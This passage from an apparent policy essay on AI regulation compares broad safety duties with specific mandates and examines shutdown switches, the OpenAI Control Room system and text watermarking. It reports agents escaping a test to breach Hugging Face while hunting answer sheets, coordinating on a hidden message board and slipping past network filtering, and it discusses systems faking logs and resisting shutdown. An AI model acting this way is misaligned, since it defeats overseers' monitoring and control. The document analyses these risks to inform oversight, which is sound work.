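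False assurance also strengthens lock-in, because few people look to replace a method they believe works. If firms in the worked example overestimated A's value by 5, the sponsor of B would have to spend 57 instead of 30 to win them over, even without a fine. AI systems can pass a required test for years before an accident reveals that the test misses a hazard.

When a mistake in such a law becomes known, it may discredit better laws too. Anthropic said in its August letter that one of the worst outcomes for the field would be for people to associate catastrophic risk regulation with burdensome or illogical rules.

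### Whether the objection ever expires

Firms can call any rule premature, since technology never stops changing. Those who raise the objection in good faith should be able to name a date or a condition that would satisfy them. Li's article includes neither, and Newsom asked for more evidence without saying how much would be enough. Anthropic gave both, expecting prescriptive rules to become more suitable once best practices had settled, possibly between August 2026 and August 2027.

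Anthropic changed its position slightly ahead of that timetable. Before that, it had backed California's SB 53, which Anthropic (2025) praised for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He called for mandatory third-party testing and for giving the government power to block dangerous models, modelled on aviation regulation. The company's framework would also require regular red-teaming and a programme to protect model weights.

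Amodei's reason was that the risks had become clear. He did not claim that the methods had matured, and the framework calls the discipline of evaluating AI "young". Anthropic thus kept to the date it had set, although its condition that the methods mature first had not been met. Its new proposals still fit much of the old argument, because they name activities such as testing without fixing the protocols. They also provide for an agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers.

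Some of Anthropic's later proposals are more exact. A draft federal bill that it circulated would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). On 30 November Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). This could take the form of a waiting period before developers could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Parekh's *AI* (2026), citing Reuters, put the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted for itself. A rule that fixes the number of days could become outdated.

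Anthropic's interests have also changed. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A rule that slows every developer can help whoever is ahead. Anthropic's request for stricter law is therefore no better proof that it is disinterested than its request for looser law was in 2024.

### Lock-in by voluntary practice

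A legislature may lose options while it waits. The firms in the worked example settle on the worse method without any law, and AI developers have also been settling on common practices. By May 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks. Marcus pointed out in *Dear Fei-Fei* that companies had already committed to much of what SB 1047 would require.

Legislators tend to write existing industry practice into statutes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest had failed, while more modest bills that mirrored industry practice had become law. Anthropic saw the permanence of law as an advantage, arguing in 2025 that a transparency law would stop developers from withdrawing disclosures that were then voluntary. Fixing a good practice in law is useful when firms would otherwise abandon it to save money, but it does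 harm when a better practice is available.

A firm can still leave a voluntary practice more easily, because it needs nobody's permission to try something new. In the example, that determined whether a sponsor spent 30 or 135. But the longer a practice has been in use, the more likely a legislature is to adopt it as the obvious standard. The June version of SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Anthropic asked for 15 days, citing its own experience of releasing models, and SB 53 allows 15 days.

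## The case for broad duties first and specific rules later

Legislators can leave specific techniques out of a law at first and add them later. Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024 that laws on frontier AI begin with broad duties, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level", and become more specific as best practices emerge. Their proposal depends on close oversight in the meantime. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would also urgently need to hire people who can judge what developers show them.

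### How specific, and who decides

For each requirement, Schuett and colleagues ask what the maximum level of detail should be and who should specify it. More detail makes sense if experts understand the risk and know what behaviour reduces it. Detail is also useful when firms need legal certainty or when their interests conflict with the public's. The legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards can supply the detail. The choice depends on who has the expertise, how often the requirement will need updating, whose incentives fit the requirement's purpose, and whether higher bodies can supervise lower ones.

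Red-teamers can miss a dangerous ability unless they know how to draw it out, for instance by giving the model tools or training it further. The best way to do this differs between models, and a developer's staff know their own models best. Schuett and colleagues conclude that even voluntary standards should not yet prescribe a detailed testing regime. They would allow much more detailed rules on what developers must report, because governments already know roughly what information to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

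They applied the two questions to nine practices that the UK government listed in 2023.

| Practice | How specific the requirement should be | Who could supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities | Broad | Developers, under a regulator's oversight |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Broad at every level | Developers |
| Reporting on models and incidents | Quite specific | Regulators |
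| Security controls, including for weights | In the middle | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulators for software flaws; standards bodies and companies for the rest |
| Labels for AI-generated material | Rather specific | Standards bodies, drawing on developers' expertise |
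| Research on risks | Broad, except on access for outside researchers | Mostly developers, academics and civil society |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Broad | Standards bodies, which could set objectives but not methods |
| Controls on training data | Broad | Standards bodies, which could recommend practices |

Shutdown appears on the list only as readiness to withdraw a model quickly, under misuse. Human oversight of individual decisions does not appear.

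Schuett and colleagues' least convincing conclusion is that labelling rules should be detailed. They concede that tampering can defeat watermarks and that best practices do not yet exist, which by their own test should keep the requirement broad. They favour detail because AI companies could adapt standards from other fields, but an adapted standard may still fail against tampering.

### Broad duties in state law

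California's SB 53 comes closest to the first stage of this plan. It applies in full to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased weights. The developer must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. But SB 53 sets no standard for the framework's content, and developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage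 the risks.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From 2028, Illinois will also require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

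California nearly had such a duty. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them to satisfy opponents, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In September 2026 the governor signed two laws that prepare for audits without requiring frontier developers to undergo them. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). An article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the review system as voluntary. By contrast, SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, the only requirement of its kind in the country, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson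 (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

### The seven assumptions, two years on

Schuett and colleagues stated seven assumptions behind their advice and accepted that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of them proved doubtful. They assumed that experts understood the risks poorly and that the risks were changing fast. Events have supported this. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. SB 53 is mostly broad, but it probably missed this first serious case because of one precise definition, which counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators now have a real incident to draft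 from, however, so this particular risk is better understood than it was in 2024.

The assumption that many safety practices are immature still holds. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's audit laws partly because national and international standards were still developing. Schuett and colleagues also thought developers were best placed to improve those practices. OpenAI's stronger security for training and evaluation took "substantial engineering work" and a lot of computing power, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Few outsiders could have supplied either. But although OpenAI was able to build safeguards, it did not have adequate ones before its models attacked another company.

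More evidence now supports the assumption that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Of 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened a commitment, deleted it or moved it out of the framework. But developers also added 173 new commitments, and some of the deleted ones may have been useless, as Amodei said of many items on Anthropic's own list. Schuett and colleagues admit that poor incentives do not clearly favour their approach. A firm that cannot be trusted to interpret a broad duty may also exploit loopholes in a specific rule.

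The case also assumes that regulators lack expertise and information, but can judge a developer's practices better than they can write detailed rules. SB 53 hardly tests this, because it gives no agency the job of deciding whether a framework is good enough. The EU's approach may test it. Developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit frameworks that meet specified criteria to the EU's AI Office (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

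The last assumption, that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, seems to hold for the largest firms. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 covers in full.

### Developers as their own examiners

SB 53 lets developers choose the promises that the state will hold them to. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also concludes that the law produces "disclosure of intent" where catastrophic risk requires verified compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading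 companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

Readers also struggle to see when a promise changes. Zhu checked 392 substantive changes against the developers' accounts of their revisions. For 64% of the changes, readers could not tell from the account what kind of commitment had changed and in which direction, and 30% were missing from the account altogether. The 64% figure rose to 70% for weakened commitments and fell to 52% for strengthened ones. It was 60% for three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, and only AI models, not a second person, checked Zhu's coding. Still, there is no sign that the duty to justify changes has made them easier to spot.

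Defenders of the staged approach can fairly reply that they never proposed self-assessment alone. California enacted the broad duty without most of the oversight meant to accompany it. This reply answers the objection in principle, but oversight is the expensive and contested part of the plan, so legislatures may often pass the duty without it.

Illinois's audits should help, but a company can still pass by following a weak plan. An auditor who reads only the latest version will also miss any earlier weakening that the company didn't announce. Zhu would require developers to list each substantive change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the plan. This would be a specific rule about information, an area where Schuett and colleagues think the law can already be detailed.

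### Enforcing an ambiguous promise

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards the framework required at that level against deception and sabotage by the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence.

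A specific rule might have settled the matter, but not one requiring a test of independence, because no reliable test existed. The legislature could instead have required the safeguards for every model at the high risk level unless the developer proved them unnecessary. Inspectors could have enforced that rule, though some developers would have had to use safeguards their models did not need.

In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to resolve, since a document is either public or not. Developers who make precise promises therefore face more risk of enforcement than those who make vague ones, which gives them a reason to be vague. Zhu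 found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from their danger thresholds. Google DeepMind, for example, dropped "e.g. 2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

California has begun to use its general powers too. Its attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company, alleging deceptive safety claims and calling it a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Deception and nuisance laws don't require any particular safety technique, so the case could show how far courts can apply broad duties to AI.

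### Whether the specific rules will come

Sceptics can also doubt that legislators will ever write the more specific rules. SB 53 sets no date for them. A state department will recommend changes each year to the definitions of who is covered, but the legislature would have to act on those recommendations. The legislature earlier removed a power that would have let the attorney general adjust part of the scope by regulation. Tougher bills could fail, as the strictest ones in CSIS's comparison did.

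Some evidence points the other way. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to add mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, who heads the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. The request followed an accident, and legislators may adopt specific rules because something has gone wrong, whether or not the methods have matured.

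Regulation does not always move from broad to specific. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and came to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues cite this history and point out that nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry, while AI regulators have less expertise than AI companies.

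### Three questions of fact

Much of the disagreement between supporters of mandates, their critics and those who would start with broad duties is about facts. One question is whether the techniques work. If a particular safeguard does little to reduce harm, a broad duty at least leaves firms free to try something else. Another is whether firms would keep improving their methods under a mandate, since a premature rule does much less harm if they do than if they stop looking for better ones. A third is whether legislators and regulators can update the law as techniques change. They will need a way to remove outdated requirements if they mandate techniques now, and will have to return to add the detail if they start with broad duties.

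## Does required shutdown capability work?

The value of a shutdown mandate depends largely on which copies of a model it covers, since a developer can stop only those running on its own machines. It also depends on whether anyone notices a problem in time to use the switch. Refineries and chemical plants already have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous, but many AI systems lack the fixed location and single operator that a plant has.

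### SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a full shutdown as halting the model's training, the model itself if the developer controlled it, and any derivatives the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies and versions that someone had trained further. The developer's safety protocol also had to describe when it would carry out a full shutdown.

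The June 2024 version of the bill limited the shutdown requirement to what the developer controlled for derivatives, but not for the original model. In its analysis of that version, *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless assured the open-source community that "the models they download will not contain an immutable kill switch". Legislators later applied the same limit to the original model.

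The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has a similar limit. It would cover only companies that meet its thresholds for computing power ($100 million) and annual revenue ($500 million) and offer the system to others through a hosted service or similar interface. These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, they would have to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Department of Homeland Security identifies as risking a serious incident or breaking the law or the terms of service.

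The bill leaves the difference between stopping inference and shutting down undefined. It also sets no time limit for either and requires no drills.

A company that broke these rules would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Even the lower maximum would be severe for the smallest covered company, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system, or $20 million a day, would lose more revenue by obeying a complete shutdown order than it would pay in fines for defying it. The department could still ask the attorney general to take such a company to court.

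The bill would require the department to issue the binding rule within 90 days of enactment, but the department's voluntary technical standards would not be due until day 180. Companies could spend three months under a legal duty before the department published its advice on how to meet it. This gap matters less if the first rule only repeats the four functions, and the department would have to renew the rule every year anyway. The bill also forgives a violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, which is reasonable for a fault found in a drill but harder to justify if the switch fails during an emergency.

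### Other proposals from 2026

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave AI companies in control of the shutdown switch. Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill in September. But shutting down a system loses its owner money and customers, so Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, thinks incentives are "just not aligned" with using a switch, even where one is trivial to build (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*).

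On 18 September 2026, two years after his veto, Newsom signed an executive order directing California's officials to promote a shutdown mechanism for frontier models and to test it regularly, Stan reported. The order is addressed to officials, so it does not itself impose a duty on developers, but it calls for regular tests, which H.R. 9917 lacks.

Proposals to require an AI kill switch include S. 5417 in the Senate and a House bill from Representative Kean, according to *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The explainer notes that only some of the proposals would let government officials order the switch's use.

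In September, the British government rejected calls for a shutdown switch, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The title comes from a quotation about systems "created in the US". The objection that a British switch would not stop such systems has some force, since British officials cannot shut down an American data centre. But this objection is about jurisdiction and does not count against a duty in the country where the developer is based.

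### Where someone can stop a system

Feldgoise and colleagues describe several levels at which someone could intervene, from the chips and buildings that run a system to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control, which may not be the developer. The owner can act narrowly or broadly. At the network level, it might block one address or cut the connections between many, while at the physical level it might disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

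The right level of intervention depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can restrict that customer's access. If an agent (a system that acts on its own) has escaped without the operator's knowledge, several companies may have to act together. Whoever gives the order needs to know the source of the problem, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them. H.R. 9917 requires companies to have shutdown switches but does not require anyone to compile that information beforehand.

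*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, arranges the options into six steps, in the order authorities would try them. The last column of the table compares these steps with the duties in H.R. 9917.

| Step | Who acts | Why it can fail | Duty in H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough | None; companies must report incidents they become aware of |
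| 2. Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that no human knows about | Partial; companies must be able to suspend accounts |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control | Yes |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | None |
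| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre landlords | Officials must reach many firms, one missed path is enough, and their legal powers are untested or unsuitable | None |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad | None |

Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise measure and costs the most. It may also fail to shut a data centre down, since in two recent events data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity fast enough. They also accept that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can find it.

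The steps can fail together. A capable system acting to avoid shutdown could give its operators false logs to avoid detection, and could deceive or pressure the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. Adding more switches therefore gives less protection than it would against ordinary equipment faults, where one part's failure rarely causes another's.

Colgan and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented servers in a data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account and shows the firm falsified logs. The developer can't shut the agent down because the licence gives the developer no control over the modified agent or the hardware.

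H.R. 9917 would probably not help here. A mid-sized firm may well earn less than $500 million from the agent, in which case the bill would not cover it. The bill might cover the developer, but the developer would have no means of carrying out a shutdown order.

### A model on the developer's own servers

Vermeer told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", because somebody can unplug a cable. The best evidence about cutting off a service with many customers comes from 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.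 The department lifted the controls later that month.

Anthropic could thus end all access to a hosted model but could not single out one class of user. H.R. 9917 requires both kinds of action. Suspending one known account is easy, but to suspend a "use pattern", a developer must first recognise that pattern among its customers. It may be unable to do so, just as Anthropic was unable to identify its customers' nationality.

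A developer can be slow to stop a training run even when it controls the run and knows about a problem. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it carried on for roughly two and a half hours after the alert, until staff stopped it manually.

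The company later described a better system in *Control Room*. The central software of the same name tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system stops a job. Monitoring software sends Control Room the job's identity. When that job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the system stores permissions temporarily, and OpenAI is working to shorten it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system blocks all requests from the jobs it covers.

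Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have resisted shutdown in tests, so it helps that this design does not rely on the model's cooperation. By November, Control Room covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The company has separate arrangements for taking down the models it offers to customers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists the halt as one of a wider set of safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

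The 35 seconds are measured from the decision to stop, and in September that decision was only part of the problem. If Control Room had worked perfectly and acted on the alert without waiting for staff, the agent would still have had outside contact for almost 13 minutes, compared with about 2 hours and 40 minutes in reality. More than nine-tenths of those 13 minutes would have passed before the alert. OpenAI would now gain more from noticing trouble sooner than from shutting agents down faster.

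Someone also needs the authority to use the shutdown capability. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt deployment independently of the company's executives. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". SB 1047 addressed part of this problem by requiring developers to state their conditions for a shutdown in advance. H.R. 9917 would let the department order a shutdown itself, but would not require the company to decide beforehand who within the company may order one.

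### Copies of downloadable weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no list of the copies people make, and Rep. Ted Lieu accepts that his bill, as written, would not affect such models. In an interview on his office's website, he called them "a difficult problem" because lawmakers can't work with the companies to fix a model that people have already downloaded. He did not rule out including them in an alert system later.

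The bill lets the department revisit the question. When it updates the definitions of who and what the law covers, the department would have to consider how developers make their weights available. But developers would still have no way to stop the copies under a wider definition, so extending the duty to every copy would amount to a ban on open release, much as Fei-Fei Li feared from SB 1047. Congress should debate such a ban openly instead of leaving it to a rule about shutdown switches.

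The bill could still cover a company that earns enough from hosting a downloadable model, and require it to be able to shut down its own service. A shutdown might interrupt an attacker who relies on that company, but not one who has a private copy of the model.

Chips might one day be built to enforce a shutdown. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could need a regular signal from the authorities, perhaps every minute, and stop working if none arrived. This could stop downloaded copies running on such chips, but not those running on existing chips without the feature. An error or an attack on the signal could also halt every system that depended on it. A law that required this design now would commit manufacturers to an untested method that they could not easily remove from chips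 they had already sold.

Vermeer thinks stopping a system worldwide would be almost impossible, but he believes local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far, which began on the developers' own machines.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious of them was the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which led to Lieu's bill. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking ability and had prompted them to pursue advanced attacks. The agent that escaped combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with a model the company had not yet released. According to Semafor, the models were looking for the answer sheets to the evaluation.

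H.R. 9917 appears not to cover this breach. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the breach is still covered, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a reasonable defence.

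The exclusion is sensible because without it, a developer would have to report an incident whenever a model tried to sabotage its own shutdown in an experiment, and might run fewer experiments. Congress could keep that benefit and close the gap by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment. It would also have to extend the duty to unreleased models. SB 1047 did better on this point because it required the switch before training began, whether or not the developer released the model.

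Neither bill's shutdown switch would necessarily have prevented the breach. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes for one another on a message board that employees did not know about. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", and it has since expanded its monitoring. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, described watching agents' logs closely as "101 of agent monitoring". The failure came at the first step of the Brown ladder, where H.R. 9917 imposes no duty.

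### When stopping a model does harm

A shutdown can cause damage, because hospitals, utilities and businesses may depend on the model. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, argued in the Washington Examiner that a mandatory switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure (*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*). They want the law to focus instead on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. These measures would help, but an operator would still need a way to deal with a system that is already misbehaving.

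One new danger is that somebody could trigger the switch by mistake or on purpose. Control Room refuses all requests when it breaks down. This design works well for research, where a false alarm wastes some computing time, but in a service that hospitals use, it would turn a fault in the switch into a medical problem. A rule requiring every switch to stop the model when the switch fails would therefore be right for training but risky for some deployed systems.

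Narrow measures reduce the cost of responding to a false alarm. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a suspected incident is real, and that it would cause $1 billion of damage if it were. The expected damage is $100 million. If a complete shutdown costs users $200 million, it does more harm than good on average, even if it works. If suspending one account costs $10,000 and would stop the incident just as well, officials should do it even if the chance that the incident is real is only one in 50,000. But a narrow measure has this advantage only when someone knows which account to suspend.

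H.R. 9917 reflects this reasoning. The department would have to consider requiring a graduated approach, in which a company could slow a system, disable one of its abilities, or move users to a backup or an earlier version before shutting it down. It would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and any emergency order would have to be proportionate. These provisions are among the bill's best, although the department could still decide not to require the graduated approach.

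The safeguards against a mistaken order are weaker. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The department would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before the company had a decision, though the company could also go to a federal appeals court. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the question of how businesses that rely on a model would keep operating.

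The grounds for an order are also broad. Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warned in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 is more specific than the export law behind the June order, because it requires the department to find that a covered incident has occurred. But a model concealing one action from a monitoring system can count as a covered incident, even if nobody is harmed. Much would depend on how officials interpreted "proportionate".

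### Which duty rests on proven methods

The evidence supports requiring developers to be able to stop training, testing and public use on every machine they control. Anthropic's suspension in June showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from all its users, and OpenAI can now halt research jobs in under a minute. This requirement is closer in scope to SB 1047's final clause than to H.R. 9917, which seems not to cover unreleased models. No developer has shown that it can recall published weights, and cutting off power or network access during an emergency depends on companies and legal powers that the developer does not control.

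The law should also require drills. OpenAI believed in September that its training run would stop automatically, and learned during a real incident that it would not. A drill takes little effort. Staff start a harmless job, order it to stop and time how long it takes to halt. An inspector could watch, which makes this duty easier to enforce than most others legislators have proposed for AI. Developers could report the time from alert to halt as well as from order to halt, since the second figure alone would leave out any delay before staff gave the order.

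A legislature can require a shutdown capability and leave the engineering open, as both bills do. It doesn't need to prescribe Control Room's design, or write 35 seconds into a statute when OpenAI is already trying to do better. OpenAI built its system after its own accidents, without any such law, so a mandate would improve safety most at developers that have not yet had an accident. Shutdown would still depend on people noticing that something had gone wrong, and the methods for that are much less mature than the shutdown mechanism.

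## Do required watermarks and provenance labels work?

Watermarks and provenance labels are meant only to help people notice that AI made or altered a picture, recording or text. Whether they work depends largely on who made the content. Most people who use an image generator have no reason to hide it, so a mark on their pictures only has to survive ordinary handling. A fraudster will try to remove the mark. A news photographer instead needs to prove that a picture is real.

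### Signed metadata, watermarks and visible labels

Signed metadata is a note attached to a file. The software that makes the file computes a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the content, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then use a matching public key to check which company signed the file and whether it has changed since. A valid signature is strong evidence of a file's origin, but many programs discard the note when they save or upload a file, so the lack of a signature doesn't show where the file came from.

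An imperceptible watermark consists of slight changes to pixels, sounds or word choices that a detector can find but a person can't notice. Because these changes are part of the content itself, the watermark can survive when the metadata is gone. However, the detector returns a probability, and one company's detector usually cannot read another company's watermark.

A visible label, such as the letters "AI" in the corner of a picture, is the only kind of mark that informs people who don't go looking for it. It is also the easiest to remove, and anyone can add one to a genuine photograph.

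Watermarks and provenance labels cannot show whether content is true. An AI-generated diagram may be accurate, and an unaltered photograph may have a false caption.

### How much text a watermark needs

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way to mark text that is easy to analyse. Each time the model chooses a word, the software uses a secret key to sort the vocabulary into "green" words and the rest, and nudges the model towards the green ones. A person who doesn't know the key will use green words only as often as chance predicts. The detector counts the green words in a text of *T* words, where *g* is the share of the vocabulary that is green, and computes a score:

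z = (green count − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

The numerator is the number of green words beyond what chance predicts. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number normally varies in unmarked text.

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green, so *g* is 0.25. An unmarked text of 200 words will contain about 50 green words. If a text contains 90, z is about 6.5, which unmarked text would reach less than once in a billion times. If a text has only 20 words and 9 are green, the green share is still 45%, but z is only about 2.1, and roughly 4% of unmarked passages of this length contain at least 9 green words. A teacher who treated a score this high as proof would wrongly accuse about 400 of every 10,000 students who wrote their passages unaided.

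For a given share of green words, z grows with the square root of the text's length. If editing halves the excess of green words, from 20 percentage points to 10, the text has to be four times as long to reach the same score. Factual writing is also hard to watermark, because a model listing capital cities, for example, has almost no choice of words, and the software can rarely steer it toward green ones. If only a quarter of the words in a text left any choice, the excess might fall to 5 points, and the detector would need 16 times as much text as it would at 20 points.

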